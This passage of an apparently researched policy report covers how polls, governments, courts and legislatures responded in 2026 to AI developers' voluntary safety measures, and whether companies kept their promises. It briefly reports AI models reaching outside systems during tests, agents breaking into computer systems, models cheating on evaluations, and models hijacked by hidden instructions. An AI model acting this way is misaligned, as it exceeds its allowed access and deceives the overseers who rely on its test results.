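The poll's 38-point lead for government over companies looks far larger than the 3 points in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. The poll asked voters to choose directly between the two, whereas the experiment made authorship one of three features that people weighed at once. The poll is a good guide to how people answer a campaigner who asks "should this be voluntary?", and the experiment is a good guide to how much that answer matters to them compared with other things.

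Pollsters with less of a stake in the outcome found similar majorities. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in September that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, in a survey that two polling firms owned by the marketing group Stagwell conducted for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies.

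These polls were taken after years of voluntary safety frameworks, and the June and September polls were also taken after Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview. The companies' precautions had not satisfied most Americans, but the polls can't show whether demand for law would have been higher without those precautions.

### What the experiments predict for the September 2026 accord

The accord of 29 September looks at first like the programmes that most reduced support for law. It was broad in the experimenters' terms, since six leading companies signed it. It was also fairly shallow, since CNA reports that it has no stated consequences for a company that does not comply. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to The National's *Trump, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk try to calm voter fears* (2026). If people respond to AI programmes as they did to insecticide programmes, the lack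 of penalties might not have reduced the accord's effect on opinion by much.

But the accord did not cover the whole industry. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch that day, but neither company was among the six signatories. In Malhotra and colleagues' follow-up, a 5% gap in participation reduced the effect on officials by more than a third. Supporters of an AI law could likewise point to incomplete participation, and add that an American accord does not bind Chinese developers.

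The companies also did little to suggest that the problem was solved. The National reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the agreement "good steps forward" and said it was not the only thing they would ever do. Reports of AI agents breaking into computer systems gave people another reason not to be complacent. But President Trump dismissed calls for more regulation that same day, so people had little reason to think that the companies' cooperation had made a law more likely. In the Walmart study, support for a law seemed to rise because people believed that a company would not fight it.

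A rough estimate of the fall in support the polls would need to detect starts with the 10 to 11 points found among citizens when a whole industry joins. If incomplete participation weakens the effect as much for citizens as it did for officials, the fall shrinks to 6 or 7 points. Navigator Research found in early October that 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit. If only the other 41% reacted, average support across the population would fall by less than 3 points. With Kim and colleagues' weaker result for industry-wide action, the fall would be under half a point.

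The first major poll to begin close to the signing had a margin of error of 2 points. Even if the pollsters had asked an identical question just beforehand, the two results could have differed by nearly 3 points by chance alone. The polls might therefore have missed an effect of the size predicted by the experiment that most strongly supports crowding out.

That poll, by Reuters and Ipsos, covered the six days to 5 October. CNA reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, and that 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, thought the Trump administration had not taken the risks seriously enough or at all. Of Congress, 54% thought the same. Three days later, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on a survey by the Associated Press and NORC. About 8 in 10 adults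 said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

The voluntary accord among six of the industry's leading companies did not end the demand for law, at least in its first week. Majorities of voters in both parties still wanted stricter rules.

These polls cannot show whether the accord reduced the demand, because neither report compares support for regulation with an earlier answer to the same question. Comparing answers to different questions would be misleading. For example, 91% of adults in the Quinnipiac poll thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, while roughly 80% in the later survey wanted the government to ensure human control. Unlike the 80%, the 91% includes people who answered "somewhat important". Only 74% answered "very important". Using the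 91% figure would give an apparent fall of 11 points, almost exactly what the environmental experiment would predict for a complete industry, while using the 74% figure would give a rise of 6.

Differences between the parties are equally hard to interpret. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, Democrats were only 6 points more likely than Republicans to prefer standards led by government. In the October poll, they were 19 points more likely to support stricter regulation. The wording probably explains much of the gap, because many Republicans dislike "stricter government regulation" as a general idea but support particular rules. In June, for example, 72% of them backed mandatory safety testing before release. Republicans might also have taken the accord as a sign that their president had dealt with the problem. But if Dana and Nadler's result carried over to AI, the companies' acceptance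 of safety principles should have made conservatives more willing to support a law.

As with trust, pollsters could avoid these difficulties with a randomised survey, telling half of roughly 2,600 respondents about the accord before asking everyone about regulation. They could also tell some respondents that every leading developer had signed and others that two large companies had not, as long as each description matched a real agreement or a clearly hypothetical one. That would test whether a single holdout matters as much in AI as it seemed to in the environmental study.

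In the environmental experiment, officials supported regulation the least to begin with, and their support fell by 9 to 11 points after industry-wide action. Members of Congress also hear from the companies directly, in meetings most voters know nothing about. Officials could therefore lose interest in a binding law after an agreement like the accord, even if the public still wanted one.

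## How governments have responded to developers' caution

Officials have responded to developers' caution by investigating the dangers that developers described, writing the companies' safety practices into law, endorsing promises of self-policing, and penalising a company that set limits on its own product. It is hard to tell what officials would have done without these signs of caution, because the warnings of 2026 coincided with break-ins by AI agents, an election campaign and heavy lobbying. The order of events rules out some explanations, and the details of each response suggest what officials were worried about.

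### Investigations after the Mythos warning

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, met the heads of several of the largest American banks on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that they arranged the meeting at short notice to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were protecting their systems. Anthropic says it had already discussed the model's hacking abilities with officials, so Bessent and Powell were probably not relying on the public announcement.

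Three days later Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, claimed some of the credit, saying on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the decision as its own. If officials asked for the delay, it is weaker evidence of how careful Anthropic is without such requests.

Other authorities acted within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April. EU officials met Anthropic on 15 April, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reports that European Central Bank supervisors were preparing to question banks about their defences. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) says Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international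 group of financial authorities, at the request of the Bank of England's governor.

*AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter from two British ministers to business leaders, cited tests by the government's AI Security Institute instead of Anthropic's claims. The ministers wrote on 15 April that Mythos was "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model the institute had assessed before. They added that such abilities were now doubling every four months, instead of every eight as before. The new rate would mean eightfold growth in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold at the old rate.

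The following week Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the same tests. It called the model "incrementally more capable" than earlier ones but also saw a clear escalation. Both descriptions are consistent with the AI Security Institute's own account of a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

The British response created no new duties. Ministers asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level and obtain a standard security certificate, and the cyber-security bill they mentioned was already before Parliament. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) covers a joint statement that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued on 15 May. The FCA's version ends with a note that the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations".

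Restricting the release also let Anthropic decide which governments could examine the model. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, argued on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have access, as reported in Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A European Commission spokesman then said that the Commission's enforcement powers would start in August and that it would use them to get access if necessary.

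On 1 June, two months before those powers took effect, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join the programme. The prospect of enforcement may have influenced Anthropic, but the company was adding 150 organisations that week and might have admitted ENISA anyway. Alarm about Mythos had also faded somewhat by then. Foo (2026) wrote in *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* that early fears of Mythos as a tool for attackers "now seem overstated".

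### The American argument over testing

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that asked developers to share the results of their safety tests. After the Mythos announcement, the White House began to reconsider. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), by early May officials were weighing a formal government role in vetting new models. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

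President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, by then a former adviser, had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on fears within the industry that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and slow American companies down. But days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had asked him to make testing compulsory.

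The abandoned draft would have required very little of developers. They could have chosen whether to show the government a model up to 90 days early, and one clause expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that voluntary measures, which might have been the minimum for AI policy, were the most to expect from this administration.

Trump signed a similar order on 2 June, this time without a ceremony. The review period had shrunk to 30 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, using classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. The 30 days come before a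 developer shares a model with its other trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme. Nolan reports that the White House met the leading developers on 4 August to clear up confusion about the rules.

The case for crediting Anthropic is fairly strong. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* gives a one-word explanation for the administration's change of mind, "Mythos". O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that plans for the order followed the April announcement. But Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes a separate plan for the Pentagon to test AI used by public bodies, and one of the two people who described it said that work on it began before Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by early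 May, so officials would have faced much the same problem within a month even if Anthropic had kept quiet.

Anthropic announced the capability and the caution together, so their effects are hard to separate. Officials would also have reacted to a normal release once somebody had used the model to break into a bank. The restriction mattered mainly because it gave them notice before that could happen. It probably brought American action forward by weeks or a few months but had less effect on how strict that action was. In the 12 days between the cancelled ceremony and the signing, the review period was cut by two-thirds, although nobody had shown that the models were less dangerous. Lobbying explains that change better than developers' statements about risk do.

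### Safety frameworks become legal duties

Voluntary caution has influenced government most clearly through state law. When California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, its legislators acknowledged that the idea came from developers' own practice. They found that major developers had already made safety frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

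The law's main duties apply to developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that covers much the same subjects as the voluntary ones, including which capabilities count as dangerous, what protections those capabilities require and how the company secures its model weights. The developer still chooses the capability thresholds and the protections.

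Legislators added deadlines, disclosure and penalties:

- A developer must follow the framework it publishes. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- It must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.
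- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

A developer that might once have faced only embarrassment for breaking a promise can now be fined, though the fine is small. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* gives the maximum as $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company covered by these duties, and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion. According to the article, the law also does not explicitly forbid releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The law was already in force when Anthropic withheld Mythos, and it would have allowed the company to release the model.

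Anthropic supported the bill, writing in its endorsement that the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did. When it later published its plans for complying, it welcomed that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". This support is evidence against the charge of forestalling, but it required little of Anthropic, which already met most of the requirements. Anthropic also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the document it uses to comply with the law, so any promise that appears only in the policy is still voluntary.

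New York legislators initially asked for much more than developers were already doing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed their RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that they amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the versions.

| | New York's original act | New York's amended act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
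| Yearly independent audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releases that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

The amendments removed the audit and the ban, the two provisions that would have demanded most from developers. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Much of the replacement text came from California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's concession that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A law that depends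 on developers taking due care still requires the public to trust them to some extent.

New York added its own requirement that, from January 2027, large developers register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and pay towards its costs. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication, so the state may be able to tighten the law without passing another one.

European rules go further. The EU's AI Act has a code of practice for the most capable models, which developers can choose to sign. Under the code, as under the voluntary frameworks, a company decides in advance what level of risk is unacceptable and then tests for it. But according to CMS, signatories such as Anthropic must finish assessing and reducing the risks two weeks before they put a model on the European market, and may release it only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Since 2 August 2026 the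 Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

A restricted release may leave a model outside these rules. Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on the European market in April, so it was unclear whether the act applied, even though someone elsewhere could have used the model to attack European systems. Restricting the model may therefore have protected the public but also reduced European regulators' power to inspect it.

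Legislators wanted AI laws regardless of the companies' example. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 grew out of a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 before appointing experts to advise on a replacement. New York's legislature also began with a stronger bill. Both governors rejected or weakened a strict bill, then accepted one based largely on what developers already did. Evidence from two states is limited, but it suggests that developers' voluntary frameworks made legislation easier to pass and also limited what it required. Without them, California might have passed a stricter law or, perhaps more likely after the veto, none in 2025.

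### September 2026, from a slowdown to self-policing

Federal officials moved much closer to the developers in September 2026, though not on the speed of AI development. Dario Amodei called for slower development on the 12th, and Sam Altman and the leaders of two other companies endorsed the idea the same day. Trump rebuked Amodei on social media. Seventeen days later, the two men appeared together outside the White House, having dined privately two days earlier. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the president called Amodei "fantastic" but warned him to "be careful".

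They had just signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The two-page document, as summarised by Infosecurity Magazine, recommends four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
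2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But the document states only that they "should" adopt the controls, and it has no legal force or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump expected the companies to police one another because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he planned to appoint one person and a committee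 of about ten to oversee the agreement. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time".

Endorsing outside auditors was a real change for the administration. Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience", and officials distrusted evaluators with ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses calculation to try to do the most good. Many of its supporters favour slowing AI development.

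The companies had less to change, because several had already promised to use independent evaluators and some of the other steps were under way. The third layer, which the signatories accepted in September, resembles the yearly audit that New York had removed from its law six months earlier under industry pressure, but the signatories could abandon it without a fine. In an Associated Press report that NPR carried, Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on technology and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

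Developers' calls for a slowdown were only one of several possible causes of the accord. Its content reflects the summer's break-ins more clearly than Amodei's appeal. The provision on hacking followed disclosures by three signatories that their own models had reached outside systems during tests, including four cases at Anthropic. Amodei had asked for a limit on how fast companies may develop AI, but the four layers contain no such limit.

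The midterm elections are another likely cause. The signing took place five weeks before them, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, attended. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. At the same meeting, executives agreed to make data centres more popular by supporting local schools or reducing energy costs. That would help politicians where data centres were unpopular, but it is unrelated to model safety.

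Most likely, the election and the break-ins made the White House want to be seen to act, and the slowdown calls made it easy to do so through an agreement, because the leaders had already asked for oversight in public and could hardly refuse a mild version of it. The break-ins and the polls don't explain the timing on their own, since the Hugging Face attack dated from July and the public had worried about AI for much longer. The slowdown calls in September coincided with the final weeks of the campaign. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, too late to prompt the meeting, which Axios had reported four days earlier.

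The accord is also weak evidence that voluntary action prevented a law, because someone would have had to be ready to pass one. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology, and he had dropped even a voluntary order in May before signing a milder one. The agreement could have removed a reason for Congress to legislate, but it probably did not replace any regulation the president was about to impose.

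### When officials and courts turn on the cautious company

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest example of a government punishing a developer for setting limits. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. RTÉ explains that the US government normally reserves this label for firms from countries such as China and Russia, and had never applied it to an American company. Government contractors may have to avoid a designated supplier, so Anthropic stood to lose business well beyond its own contract.

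Courts have disagreed about the designation, partly because the government used two different laws. In March a judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked it, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In April a federal appeals court declined to suspend it. In August a California federal court ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

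According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This reasoning could cause problems for other careful developers, because being able to change or restrict a model after selling it helps a company stop misuse but may also lead the military to regard the company as unreliable.

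Without its refusal, Anthropic would almost certainly not have been designated. The designation followed directly from the dispute, and OpenAI took similar work without being designated. But the government punished Anthropic for restricting what a customer could do, not for warning that its models were dangerous. Anthropic's caution over Mythos seems to have improved its standing with the government at first. By the end of April, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use new Anthropic models.

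Relations improved unevenly. On 30 April, the administration blocked an expansion of the programme that gave outside organisations access to Mythos, according to Jones Walker, a law firm. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

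The president's order, signed ten days before the letter, stated that nothing in its section on new models authorised compulsory licensing. When Trump signed it, an analyst at the Cato Institute warned that its vague terms might let officials "weaponize" it against companies such as Anthropic. Commerce instead used its separate powers over exports, so officials did not need the order.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test new frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of attacks on safeguards.

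By its own account, the government punished Anthropic for too little caution. But the company's earlier warnings may have helped to cause the intervention, since it had said publicly in April that the underlying capabilities were too dangerous to release. The letter covered only Anthropic's models, even though GPT-5.5 had by then matched Mythos. Officials may have singled out Anthropic because of its warnings, its quarrel with the Pentagon or some particular weakness in Fable's safeguards, and it is not clear from the public record which. If the warnings did contribute, they did the company more harm than mere statements usually do, because a developer that describes its own model as dangerous gives officials a reason to stop it from selling the model later.

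Private parties can also use companies' public caution against them. On 18 September, six days after the slowdown calls, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs treat the leaders' public support for slower development as an unlawful agreement among competitors. Agreements among rivals to produce less are suspect under American antitrust law because customers may get worse products or pay more. Each company can lawfully decide by itself to slow down, but it loses more that way than if its rivals slow down too.

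The September statements clearly helped prompt this suit, which would make little sense without them. A court would have to decide whether they amount to an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. The accord has no legal force, so it could not provide an exemption, yet it commits the same competitors to regular meetings. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance would help careful companies, which otherwise have to choose between coordinating under legal risk and slowing down alone.

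### Where things stood in December 2026

Members of Congress proposed binding rules despite the accord. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

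| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harm done by their models, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

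Congress had begun working on the subject before September, so the calls for a slowdown cannot explain why it took an interest. A bipartisan draft from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte was already circulating in June, the same week OpenAI published its blueprint for federal regulation. The break-ins and the elections also gave legislators reasons to act. But the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators and limits on growth resemble the employee-level access and slower development that Amodei proposed in September, although most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

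If those provisions passed, they would turn voluntary practices into legal duties, as California's law did. The MONITOR Act would go much further, since developers have not generally asked a regulator's permission to release a model. New York dropped a much looser restriction on releases, and Trump has twice approved orders or agreements that leave the final decision to the company. But by the end of the year the federal government had become less willing to rely on the companies alone, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI.

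Britain was pursuing an international agreement first. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, a danger developers have also described.

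The compact is still a proposal, and countries have not agreed whether it would be binding. A parliamentary committee asked for a British AI bill in September, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come first. Waiting for other countries could produce rules that cover more developers, but it leaves British policy dependent on governments, including the US government, that have so far preferred voluntary agreements.

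## Whether developers' conduct has matched their signals

Officials in California, New York and Washington have built policy on developers' own promises, so it matters how well developers keep them. The first large set came in 2023, when the Biden White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Apple became the sixteenth company in July 2024.

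### Scoring the promises of 2023

In the first thorough check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each indicator. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

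Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers checked three indicators for each company and found evidence for only about 8 of the 48 in total.

These scores measure disclosure. Wang and colleagues counted only what a company had published about itself and gave a zero whenever they found nothing, even though only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company that keeps 90% of its promises and publishes evidence for 60% of those would score 54%, the same as a company that keeps 54% and publishes evidence for all of them. Companies also have the best reason not to publish evidence about weight security, since detailed descriptions of their defenses could help attackers. Some zeros are even less informative, such as the one Meta got for weight security while it was giving away the weights of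 its main models.

The passes are uncertain too, because they rest on the companies' own accounts. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, since a company that scored well might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did differently because of it.

A promise to publish something is much easier to check, because a company that publishes nothing has broken it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 companies had published one by December 2025, so about 40% of the signatories still had not done so ten months after the deadline.

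### The scorecards of 2026

The broadest recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, based on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral and Z.ai had both signed up to the Seoul commitments, but two years later the index still recommended that they publish a safety framework.

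The institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and this affects the grades. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could lose marks on both without breaking any promise. The averages also depend on how each expert weighed the evidence.

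The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. The same four had once banned military uses of their models but later allowed them, although Anthropic kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The reviewers also thought that public reassurances from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' business practices or lobbying.

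A newer scorecard tests the models themselves rather than company documents. In December the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker of how models behave as agents, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a good score 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's two best models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest to hijack with hidden instructions, so a company can evidently do well on one kind of safety and badly on another.

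Gray Swan funds these evaluations itself and controls the findings. But its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee, so its high marks for OpenAI would be more credible if someone else reproduced them. The tracker also tests only how models behave, which doesn't show whether their developers have kept their commitments.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

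The most disputed change of 2026 was to the oldest safety framework, Anthropic's. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 version, under which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that has no such general rule. The table compares the older versions with the one in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

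| | 2023 to early 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause until they are | No general duty to pause |
| A rival is less careful | An exception, at first only for an extreme emergency, broadened in 2024 | The normal assumption, so the strictest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
| Anthropic must delay | Whenever it lacks the safeguards for a model's capabilities | Only for "highly capable" models, and only if it has a clear lead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |
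| Protection of weights against the most capable attackers | Due at a later safety level | Recommended for the whole industry |

"Highly capable" is a very high bar. It means roughly that a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

Even then, the policy requires no delay in a close race with at least one careless rival. People who worry about a race consider this situation the most likely, and it is the one in which a promise to pause would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but nobody could prove that it had not considered it.

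Anthropic's new rule partly resembles the successful strategy in Han and colleagues' model, where developers take precautions only with partners that have promised to do the same. In the model, though, everyone knows who has promised, and those who break their promises get caught. Anthropic's rule requires "strong evidence" about every close competitor, so one secretive company would prevent it from ever applying.

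Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the highest security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the later levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

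Williams and Freund add a fourth argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. When crossing a threshold triggers a very expensive safeguard or a pause, a company has a strong incentive to conclude that its model hasn't crossed it. A policy without those consequences might produce more honest assessments.

That incentive may already have been at work. Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals if that model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the threshold with a single, higher one. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage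 by Opus 4.6, which included some of what the detailed case would have covered.

Earlier revisions followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days late and had not established a safety margin that the policy called for. It then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the specific margin. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason each time, and some of the reasons were good. It also reported its own lapses, which outsiders might never have noticed. But a rule does little to restrain a developer that loosens it whenever compliance becomes difficult.

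In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the new policy as a broken promise, and that some no longer give any weight to safety commitments from AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was making a binding commitment. The earlier policy did contain this escape clause, but in a footnote, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct people who read the promise as binding. For more than two years, the company benefited from the reputation that this stronger reading gave it.

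### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge any adjustment, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

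OpenAI's provision is narrower than Anthropic's change. The rule stays in force until OpenAI announces an exception, and the announcement would attract attention when attention could do some good. Much depends on who decides to make an exception, and the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the internal safety group that advises them.

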